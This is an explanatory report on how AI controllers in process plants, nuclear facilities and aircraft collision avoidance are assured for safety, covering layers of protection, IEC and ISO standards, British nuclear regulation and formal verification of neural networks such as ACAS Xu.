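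The engineers then checked the trained program against the plant's past data to see whether its control was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next they fed it live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a government document from this period by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the program as purely advisory. It recommended settings within the equipment's safe operating range, and an operator decided whether to use them. Operators typed the program's values into the control system by hand before the engineers connected the program to the valves.

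These checks could reveal mistakes in the simulator, at least for conditions that occurred in the one year of data. They did not produce a failure rate. For a similar project at another company, the ministries' summary lists a further requirement, that the AI warn the operator when the plant moves outside the conditions the AI learned from. It lists no such requirement for the Yokkaichi column.

### Results and later use

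The live test ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reports that staff had to do little more than monitor it, and that the column made only products fit for sale. In Yokogawa's interview-based account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls nervous operators phoning to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

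After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for about a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40ºC. ENEOS Materials adopted the controller in March 2023. According to Yokogawa, the controller used 40% less steam than operators had used to hold the liquid level manually. This figure does not refer to the whole plant's steam consumption. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to reach 2%. By July 2026, according to Chai, it had been in full operation for three years.

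Yokogawa (2025) has since announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, where several of its learning controllers together run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Early results showed that the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. The evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa made the announcement.

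All these figures come from the supplier and its customers. But ENEOS Materials can check the steam saving against its own meters, and it has kept the controller, so the saving is probably real. The operating record is much weaker evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, 840 hours without a dangerous failure show only that such failures happen less than once in 280 hours. That bound is about 360 times the upper limit of SIL 1. Three years of continuous running without a dangerous failure would lower it to one failure a year, still about eleven times the limit.

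Even this assumes that the same program ran throughout, but Yokogawa's accounts of that are hard to reconcile. In 2023 the company announced that the same model had stayed in use after modifications to the plant. In the account based on interviews, a new and more stable version went into use in April 2022. Chai's slides list no model changes or tuning, but state that the model learned the plant's new behaviour after a modification in the second year. If the program changed, the count of failure-free hours should have restarted.

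### The layers between the controller and an accident

ENEOS Materials could accept so little evidence because it did not rely on the AI to prevent accidents. An employee told Yokogawa that the plant has its own safety instruments, and that staff can stop the AI and return to normal operation. The plant kept its alarms, its emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment, and its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The two companies also planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

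Such separation is normal in the process industries, whose safety standard, IEC 61511, is a sector version of IEC 61508. A company following it identifies possible accidents and assigns one or more layers of protection to prevent each. The standard strictly limits how much the company may rely on the ordinary control system that runs the plant. Unless engineers built that system to the safety standard, analysts must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours on average, or about once in 11 years. If it also serves as a protection layer, for example by closing a valve when a level gets too high, they may assume that it stops at most nine in ten of the dangerous events.

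A conventional controller therefore contributes little to a plant's safety case, so replacing it with a learned one does little to weaken that case. At Yokkaichi, the AI took over from people who set the valves by hand and could also make mistakes.

Engineers estimate the combined effect of the layers by multiplication. Suppose that something pushes a column towards a dangerous state once a year. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten. An independent shutdown system then fails once in 100 demands, and so does a relief valve behind it. The accident rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or one accident in 100,000 years. These numbers are only an illustration, since Yokogawa's announcements contain no failure rates for the real plant. The table shows how an AI controller could change the result:

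| Situation | Demands a year | Operator fails | Shutdown fails | Relief valve fails | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100,000 years |
| AI halves the demands | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 200,000 years |
| AI causes ten times as many demands | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| AI's failures also disable the alarm | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 years |
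| AI's failures also disable the shutdown system | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| Ten times the demands, and no shutdown system | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 years |

A controller that causes ten times as many demands makes accidents ten times as frequent, but the plant's operators would probably notice the problem long before an accident. Alarms would sound almost every month, and the shutdown system would have to act about once a year instead of once in ten years. At that rate, the per-demand limits also stop applying to the shutdown system.

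Losing a layer is worse and harder to notice. If the AI and the shutdown system read the same level gauge and it sticks at a normal reading, the AI will keep filling the column and the shutdown system won't detect a problem. Even if the shutdown system is disabled during only one dangerous demand in 20, the interval between accidents falls from 100,000 years to about 17,000.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently, so a company has to identify any sensors, power supplies, networks or people they share. At Yokkaichi the AI acts through the plant's main control system, which according to Yokogawa also contains some of the interlocks. A fault in that system could affect both the AI and those interlocks. The emergency shutdown equipment is a better safeguard if it is separate. The operators are also shared. Yokogawa counts it as a benefit that experienced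 staff no longer have to control the column by hand, but the same staff must take over when the AI stops, and they now get less practice.

The layers also make the controller's operating record much more useful. To show that accidents happen less than once in 100,000 years, a company would need about 300,000 years without one. The calculation above only requires dangerous demands to occur no more than once a year, which three years without any would show with 95% confidence. Showing that the shutdown system's failure probability is no more than 0.01 would take 300 successful test demands. The Yokkaichi plant has now run under the controller for roughly three years, but Yokogawa's announcements don't include a count of demands on the safety systems. That count would probably be in the plant's own alarm and shutdown logs.

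### What safety standards say about AI

IEC 61508 has long discouraged AI inside a safety function. Its checklists grade each software technique at each SIL, and the 2010 edition marks AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The entry covers only AI used to correct faults while a system runs, and a developer can still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor.

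Japan's ministries went further in the Liaison Council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which prohibit companies that apply them from giving machine learning any safety function at SIL 2 or above. A company whose design does this must change it, for instance by adding an independent safety system or more human involvement. If independent systems already guarantee safety, the company may not need to set any safety requirement for the AI. A mechanism that only monitors and corrects the AI's output lowers the required level by just one step.

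Japan's economy ministry helped issue the guidelines and subsidised the Yokkaichi test. The Yokogawa manager who proposed the test and the JSR manager who agreed to it had met on the committee that drafted the guidelines. The people who wrote the guidelines therefore understood the technology, but they also had an interest in guidelines that their own project could meet.

A more general scheme appears in the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The scheme sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II can meet them in part, and engineers know of extra methods to cover the rest. For class III, no adequate methods are known.

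The report then grades each use by how closely the AI is involved in safety. At level A the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only while developing that system. At level C it is outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly. At level D strict separation prevents it from affecting the safety system at all. Existing risk-reduction methods are enough for any class of AI at level D, where the AI may keep learning in service. At the other levels all learning must finish before the AI enters service, and class III technology has no accepted route to approval.

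The Yokkaichi controller seems to belong at level C, though a company would prefer to claim level D. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system, and a program that moves a column's valves almost inevitably does that. A company following the scheme would then have to show that its program belongs in class I or II, and establish whether the program learned anything new after it entered service.

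TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information and examples but sets no requirements. Those are to come in a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* entered the ISO/IEC work programme in May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, it will cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system. Progress has been slow, and the volume of worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

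### Trusting the guard instead of the AI

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the fullest defence of the reasoning behind this. It recommends trusting a learned model as little as possible, because neither testing the model nor studying its inner workings can justify very high confidence in it.

Engineers should surround the AI with simpler systems that prevent harm when it goes wrong, and should build at least some of these systems conventionally, to the usual standard of evidence. They have long done the same with bought-in software whose origins they could not check. Chai gives similar advice from the seller's side, telling manufacturers to assume that AI will fail and to ask whether their organisation can absorb the impact.

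Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning and testing. They welcome such work but argue that it improves reliability without justifying confidence in any limit on how often the AI will fail.

A guard can work only if somebody has defined what it must prevent and it can detect when that is about to happen. A distillation column meets both conditions, because engineers know which levels, pressures and temperatures are dangerous, and ordinary gauges measure them. A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because a guard that prevents collisions has to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and propose guards that contain some AI and have guards of their own, each simpler than the last or built differently, until the final one is conventional. They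 also warn that many accidents in complex systems come from unexpected interactions between components that all work as specified. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers does not account for these interactions.

The main objection to guards is that they can remove much of the AI's benefit. TR 5469 acknowledges that if the limits on a learned controller's output are too simple and strict, the controller ends up imitating the limiter. If the engineers at Yokkaichi had allowed only valve movements that an operator would have made, the AI could not have used the unfamiliar ones and would probably have saved less steam.

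Engineers can reduce this loss by setting limits on the state of the plant instead of on each command. A column responds slowly, so its level may keep rising after a valve closes. The guard therefore has to calculate the states from which a conventional controller could still bring the column back to safety, and take over before the column leaves them. Within those states, the guard does not restrict the AI. The calculation depends on an accurate model of the plant and is usually cautious, so some value is still lost. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has tried to prove mathematically how such guards behave.

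A plant owner quoted in the Liaison Council's guidelines raised a commercial version of the objection. Without better evidence of reliability, the owner would entrust AI only with unimportant equipment, which might not need inspecting at all. Yokkaichi is a counterexample, because the column is very important to the business. The AI was used there to save energy and keep quality steady, and it had plenty of room to do both within the safe limits.

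The objection is stronger when the AI's value lies in the safety function itself, such as recognising a person on a railway track, because a conventional guard cannot do that job. The owner also loses production each time a guard shuts down a column, so a controller that often triggers its guards may be safe but not worth using.

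## What nuclear regulators ask of AI

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when measurements such as the neutron level or coolant pressure leave their safe range. At Yokkaichi, the owner could accept an AI controller on modest evidence because equipment similar to a protection system was in place. The protection system itself needs much stronger evidence. British regulators had to decide how much evidence to require for ordinary software decades before anyone proposed AI, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would now expect AI to meet much the same standard.

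### Sizewell B and the limit on software

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast, began generating in the mid-1990s. *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, a set of talk slides by Wilson, shows a primary protection system with four parallel channels that vote. Because all four could share a programming mistake, the station also has a secondary protection system that does not rely on computers. In an answer recorded in Hansard (*Sizewell B*), a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

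Part of the evidence came from static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, calls the work retrospective because the analysts examined existing code. They used MALPAS, a toolset that can compare code with a mathematical specification. According to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, the engineering company Atkins planned to use MALPAS at Hinkley Point C, Britain's newer station, for the largest formal proof yet made with it.

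The 10⁻⁷ per demand that Littlewood and Strigini recalled for Sizewell B depended on both the software and a secondary system, because an accident would require both to fail. Under ONR's current guidance to its inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the best claim accepted for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. A station that needs 10⁻⁷ must get the remaining factor of 1,000 from a system that fails independently. Where the most important safety functions need two different systems and one uses a computer, ONR wants the other to work without one.

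An operator has to justify even a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. Without a robust justification, ONR assumes that a computer-based system fails in about three demands out of ten. If an operator combines three such systems, ONR generally allows a claimed combined failure rate of about 10%, rather than the 2.7% expected if they failed independently, because their software may share mistakes.

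### Excellent production and independent checking

The operator must meet two requirements to earn a better figure. The first, "production excellence", covers everything from the specification to the installed system. The developer must follow accepted standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not design the system must check each phase of the work.

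The second part is independent confidence building. A team with no ties to the suppliers examines the finished software, preferably using methods the developer did not use. For the reactor design at Hinkley Point C, ONR expected this work to include statistical testing, static analysis and validation of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. If the independent team finds many faults, ONR also loses confidence in the production process.

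ONR highly recommends statistical testing but does not accept it as a substitute for other evidence. Handling 30,000 demands without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. A laboratory can simulate that many, but showing that they resemble real emergencies is harder, which is one reason to ask for evidence about the code as well.

### Why AI fails both parts

ONR commissioned the British safety consultancy Adelard to study how AI could fit into this system. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest uses.

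Production excellence depends on the industry knowing what excellent production looks like. AI developers still work largely by experiment, and good practice may be out of date soon after someone writes it down. Even a settled standard would help less with AI than with ordinary software. In each phase of a conventional project, engineers find and remove mistakes from earlier phases by tracing requirements through the design to the code. They cannot do this with a trained network.

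The independent team has a similar problem. Static analysis can prove that the program running the network will not crash, but it reveals little about what the network has learned, so the team has to test the network by giving it inputs and checking its outputs. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values, such as a pressure just above and just below the trip point, because they know how the program behaves between boundaries. A network may go wrong far from any boundary, so correct answers for two inputs reveal little about how it handles the inputs between them. For tasks such as recognising objects, a person often has to decide what the right answer is before the team can score a test.

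Fixing a network is also difficult because it means retraining. Even the order of the training data can change how a network behaves, so Adelard expects a full revalidation after almost any change. Adelard considers it infeasible to justify AI that keeps learning in service unless the plant can tolerate anything the AI might learn to do.

### Starting with the whole system

Adelard therefore advises operators to analyse the whole system, including the sensors, valves, staff, suppliers and training data, before they look closely at the AI. It calls such a system "AI-modulated" because the usual term, "AI-enabled", presupposes a benefit. An operator can then make one or more of three arguments.

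One safety argument is that the plant can tolerate any output the AI produces. For example, an ordinary device might stop a valve from opening past a certain point. But the same argument would apply to a random number generator, so it doesn't show that the AI controls the plant well. British operators must reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, so they would still have to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller.

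Adelard is cautious about most of the safeguards meant to catch the AI's mistakes. Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs are too immature to rely on heavily, and a model's confidence score is not the probability that it is right. Limits on the AI's outputs work better but make it somewhat less useful. Human supervisors need enough time and knowledge to recognise an error, and Adelard warns that companies may appoint them mainly to take the blame. It does think AI can be useful as a second opinion that alerts an operator to a possible mistake and leaves the final decision to the operator.

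The last argument is that the AI removes more risk than it adds. A robot that spares workers a dose of radiation could qualify, provided that recovering it after a breakdown does not expose them to more. Of the three arguments, only this one allows for the possibility that an AI failure could cause harm. It depends on an estimate of how often the AI will fail, the number operators find hardest to supply.

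In September 2024, ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sorts uses of AI by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. Adelard quotes its warning that people may either second-guess an AI system constantly or trust it so completely that they stop checking. The regulators suggest adding displays of uncertainty and alarms for doubtful performance. Adelard's objection to confidence scores would also apply to the displays of uncertainty.

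The joint paper gives principles, but each country still makes its own decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a strategic plan for AI in May 2023, and Adelard still cited it as the commission's strategy in March 2026. Adelard's own scale of autonomy, which resembles the NRC's, runs from supplying information, through advice and limited control, to full autonomy.

### A route map for research

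Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) adds a third question to the regulators' two: would anyone notice the failure? A wrong but plausible answer may go undetected until other equipment is affected, so it needs stronger safeguards than an obvious one. Adelard proposes that the industry start with the easiest cases and learn from them:

| Stage | Why the risk could be acceptable | Examples |
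|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions | Predicting maintenance, sorting alarms, a chat assistant for staff |
| Safety-related, easy to limit | Conventional limits and monitors contain failures | AI that can trip equipment, with a conventional backup |
| Safety-related, hard to limit | Failure does little harm or leaves a safe state | A neural network whose decisions a simpler model can veto |
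| Safety-critical | The benefits outweigh a risk that restrictions keep tolerable | None given |

The research has three phases and four strands: a regulatory framework, skills in industry and at ONR, system design and data, and technical standards. The first phase, lasting one to two years, identifies the gaps. The second, over one to five years, would end with ONR accepting AI in systems that need only low reliability. The third, three to ten years out, includes AI in control rooms. Adelard drew up the original route map in 2021, and in 2026 judged that the industry was still early in the first phase. Adelard notes that the pace depends on how much the industry wants AI.

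### Trials without a reactor

ONR has also worked through particular uses of AI with the companies that want them, in what regulators call a sandbox. Companies present a proposed use, and the regulators discuss what evidence it would need without deciding whether to approve it. The first trial covered planning maintenance and steering robots in confined spaces, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. According to ONR's account, Adelard drafted parts of a mock safety case for that trial with money from an industry forum, and a government fund paid for the regulators' part.

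ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second trial, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C want AI to examine X-ray images of welds. One model would look for defects and another would identify the ones that matter. A radiographer would then review every film with a serious defect but only a sample of those the AI had cleared.

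The target is to detect 90% of serious defects with 95% confidence, which is already the industry standard. This is far easier to prove than the reliability of a protection system. An AI that found all 29 serious defects in a test would pass, since a model that detected only 90% of them would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. But the 29 defects would have to be representative, and good manufacturing makes defects scarce. The developers have also trained and tested their models only on images that contain defects, so the tests cannot show how often the AI would raise a false alarm over a sound weld. False alarms would reduce the estimated saving of £20 million per new station.

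The other uses involve radioactive waste. In one, a model uses video of falling drops of sludge to estimate how runny the sludge is and recommend how far to fill a container. The preliminary target is for it to be correct on two drops out of three, and qualified staff make the decision. ONR cites a published estimate from Sellafield, the company that runs Britain's largest nuclear site, that puts the savings at £100 million to £500 million.

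In the other, AI picks out particular items from mixed waste. People now do this by eye, combined with a radiation check, and no items end up in the wrong category. The companies want to keep it that way while working faster. The model detects about 80% of the items it is meant to find. A conventional radiation detector would verify the ones it picks out, but the designers would also need a way to catch the roughly 20% it misses.

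ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why these concepts would conflict with existing regulation. This is weaker than approval because ONR based it on limited information, does not treat it as a formal position, and would have a separate team assess any real application. The separation matters because the project was meant to speed up the use of AI. Companies would also have to reassess a model before moving it to a new use, and might struggle to get test evidence from suppliers who regard their data as a trade secret.

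The trial cost little compared with the savings the companies hope for. The Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation* gives the government grant as £261,028. But ONR had to compete for the money, and it says this way of funding may not deliver future trials when industry needs them. Having industry pay is one of the options it is considering. This would make trials easier to schedule, but it would also make it more important to keep them separate from approval decisions.

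### What plants use now, and what they cannot

In April 2026 ONR still found only limited examples of AI in operation at nuclear sites, especially in support of safety. The weld and waste systems remain under development. Adelard considers document search among the easiest uses to justify, if the tool only retrieves the relevant page. A tool that summarises plant data is harder to justify, because staff may not notice that it has left something out.

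Training simulators are another likely place for AI. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported in October 2026 that two suppliers, Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, had agreed to combine their products. Instructors would describe a scenario in ordinary language and receive automatic summaries of how trainees performed. The companies also plan tools that explain the plant's physics and support operators' decisions. Even a use with "minimal safety risk" carries some risk, because an operator who learned a wrong explanation in the simulator could act on it in the control room.

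British regulation does not list functions forbidden to AI, but ONR's general rule for computers has much the same effect. Without a robust justification, ONR would credit an AI protection system with working only seven times out of ten when needed. To get more credit, the system must meet the two-part requirement, which AI cannot yet do for complex tasks. Adelard thinks AI will probably not be an option for some highly critical functions, and would allow full autonomy only where nothing the AI does can cause harm, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

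Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a more ambitious plan, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026). Quoting the state newspaper China Daily, Zaremba lists five layers of AI: shared data, models of the physics, control of equipment, coordination of AI agents, and continuous improvement. They would cover the system's whole life, from design to maintenance.

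This is still a plan, as China is developing the platform on which engineers would verify the system, and Zaremba reports no reactor that the system controls. In an accelerator-driven reactor, a particle beam keeps the nuclear reaction going, and the reaction dies away when the beam stops. If ADANES works this way, as its name implies, a simple conventional switch that stops the beam could guard against many of the AI's mistakes, although the fuel would still need cooling afterwards. The "continuous evolution" layer would be hard to justify in Britain if it means the AI learns while it controls equipment.

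### Whether caution blocks useful tools

Many people in British government and industry think nuclear regulators are too cautious. The government-appointed Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) called for radical reform in its interim report. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* quotes a call to move away from "a culture that resists new technology". In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's final recommendations, including a programme to spread digital technology and AI. It also plans to merge ONR with the defence nuclear regulator. American Nuclear Society's *U.K. releases new plans to speed nuclear deployment* describes the new body's planned approach as "risk-based (as opposed to risk-averse)".

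ONR accepts part of the criticism. In its corporate plan for 2026–27, it promises to be less risk-averse, and its chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, is quoted in S&P Global's *‘Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty* (2026) on the "real urgency" to change how regulators work. But ONR denies that its rules keep AI out. British nuclear law mostly sets goals and lets operators choose how to meet them, so a company can propose AI without waiting for a new rule. ONR (2024) had already set out how its approach fits the government's five principles for AI, which include safety, transparency and accountability. However, Adelard found very little discussion anywhere of how to turn such principles into evidence for a particular system, so they give operators little practical help.

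Much of the complaint is about the cost and delay of building power stations and has little to do with AI. Adelard does list slow regulatory change as a possible obstacle to AI, but it also lists scarce experts, operators who do not understand the technology, and the expense of producing evidence. Excessive caution would still do harm, because people go on doing a repetitive job near radioactive material while a waste-sorting system waits for approval.

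Under ONR's sensible approach, an operator can start with strict controls, such as having people recheck the AI's work, and relax them as data on its errors accumulates. This suits waste sorting because the AI would make many decisions a day and staff could find its mistakes by checking the items again. A protection system may go years without being needed, so early operation would reveal almost nothing about whether it works. A less risk-averse regulator could approve the sorting system sooner, but could approve the protection system sooner only by accepting weaker evidence.

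## Proving properties of a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

Adelard objected to testing neural networks partly because correct answers for two inputs reveal little about the inputs between them. A mathematical proof can cover all those inputs at once if the network is small enough. The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn when another aircraft comes too close. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of the system's prototype networks. They proved most of the properties for at least some of the networks and found a real mistake.

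### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is a newer design, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its developers calculated in advance the best advice for a huge number of situations, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of needless alerts, and stored the answers in a table. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, the developers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

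Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft are too close in height determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The network scores five options: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the option with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers.

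Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule, that many encounters without a failure would show a failure rate below one in 500,000, if the simulations were representative. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for a neural network, because the network also gives answers for all the situations between those in the table.

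One of their properties is that when another aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". To make this precise, an engineer sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the five inputs. Call the set of all inputs within these limits D. The property is then:

for every input x in D: clear(x) > min(weak left(x), weak right(x), strong left(x), strong right(x))

Here clear(x) is the score for "clear of conflict", and the other scores are named the same way. The inequality means that for every input in D, at least one turn has a better score than "clear of conflict". A solver searches for a counterexample, an input in D for which "clear of conflict" scores at least as well as every turn. If it finds one, the property is false, and engineers can study that input. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in D.

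### A two-neuron network by hand

A neuron in these networks adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this a ReLU. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 1, and that the output y must never exceed 1.5. The simplest way to prove this is to push the whole interval through the network instead of a single number, and work out the range of each neuron in turn:

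| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

With the full interval, the upper bound is 2, so the proof fails. The bound is correct but too loose because it adds the largest h₁ to the largest h₂, although no single x makes both large. Splitting the interval at zero solves the problem. In each half, one neuron is always off, so the upper bound falls to 1, and the two halves together cover every permitted input.

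If the requirement had been that y never exceeds 0.9, splitting could not have proved it, because it is false. The interval from 0.9 to 1 would keep failing, and trying x = 1 would give a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once.

### Why the cost grows so fast

Once every neuron is fixed as either on or off, the network is a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard technique from the 1940s, can quickly settle whether a property holds. But each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases. Twenty neurons give about a million cases, and the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Splitting the input ranges instead works reasonably well with five inputs, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and halving the range of each once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

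Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues wrote, delays splitting as long as possible. It runs the simplex method while temporarily allowing a neuron's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after it has repaired the same neuron five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds, which often shows that other neurons can only be on, or only off. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the rest often needed no splitting.

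This made the ACAS Xu networks manageable, though not quick. The table gives a selection of the results:

| Situation and property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, slower aircraft: the "clear" score stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
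| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 hours and 3 hours |
| Aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| Large difference in height: never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | Ran out of time |
| Large difference in height after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | Refuted for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

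On eight simpler questions, with a four-hour limit on each, the best general-purpose solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in 93 seconds or less.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method, including theirs, is guaranteed to be efficient on every case. They showed that any 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network. A solver can still be fast on the networks that engineers build, but engineers can't be sure beforehand that it will finish in a reasonable time.

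### The 2026 competition and the limits of scale

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. Three of them answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including those that Reluplex had failed to answer, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47. Part of the improvement comes from graphics processors, but the methods are also better. The leading tools now combine a refined version of the interval calculation above with clever choices about where to split.

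The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did as follows on some of the other problems:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier with 200 categories | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

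The power-grid problem is the closest to heavy industry. A network predicts how much each generator should produce, and the tools check that its answers do not break the limits on voltage, line loading and generation by more than a set tolerance. As the table shows, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which presumably leaves most neurons fixed on or off. The transformers are tiny by comparison, but their arithmetic is more complicated than a ReLU's, and the designers of that benchmark had removed the easy questions.

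Transformers matter because language models are built from them. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as the larger of these two and more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Most leading developers no longer publish the size of their best models. Verification tools improve every year, but nothing in the competition suggests that they will soon close a gap this large.

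One benchmark does involve language, but researchers work around the problem by leaving the language model out of the proofs. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters decides from 30 numbers whether, for example, a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools proved 418 properties of such small networks and refuted 662.

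Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it loses some accuracy. In one set of image classifiers, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of a pixel's brightness range classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under any such change. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

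Eight of the 13 tools made at least one mistake, either giving a wrong answer or claiming a counterexample without supplying a valid one. ACT reported proving all 200 transformer properties, far more than any rival, but gave ten faulty answers on other problems. The organisers can't easily tell whether its 200 proofs are right, because the designers of that benchmark had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, received no penalties, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to output a proof that a separate program can check. A regulator would then not have to trust the tool or whoever wrote it, which matters more as AI writes more of the tools.

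### What the proofs leave open

Even when a solver correctly refutes a property, people have to decide whether the network or the property is at fault. When Reluplex refuted the claim that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option for a distant aircraft, the developers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so a drone that is already turning may be told to continue. For the refuted claim about the previous advice "weak left", however, the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

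Proofs of conventional software, such as railway signalling programs, have the same weakness. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that deciding to approve a formula does not prove that it matches the requirement. The problem is worse for a neural network because engineers can specify only parts of what it should do. The ten ACAS Xu properties do not include collision avoidance itself. To prove that the drone avoids collisions, engineers would have to model how both aircraft move after each piece of advice, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

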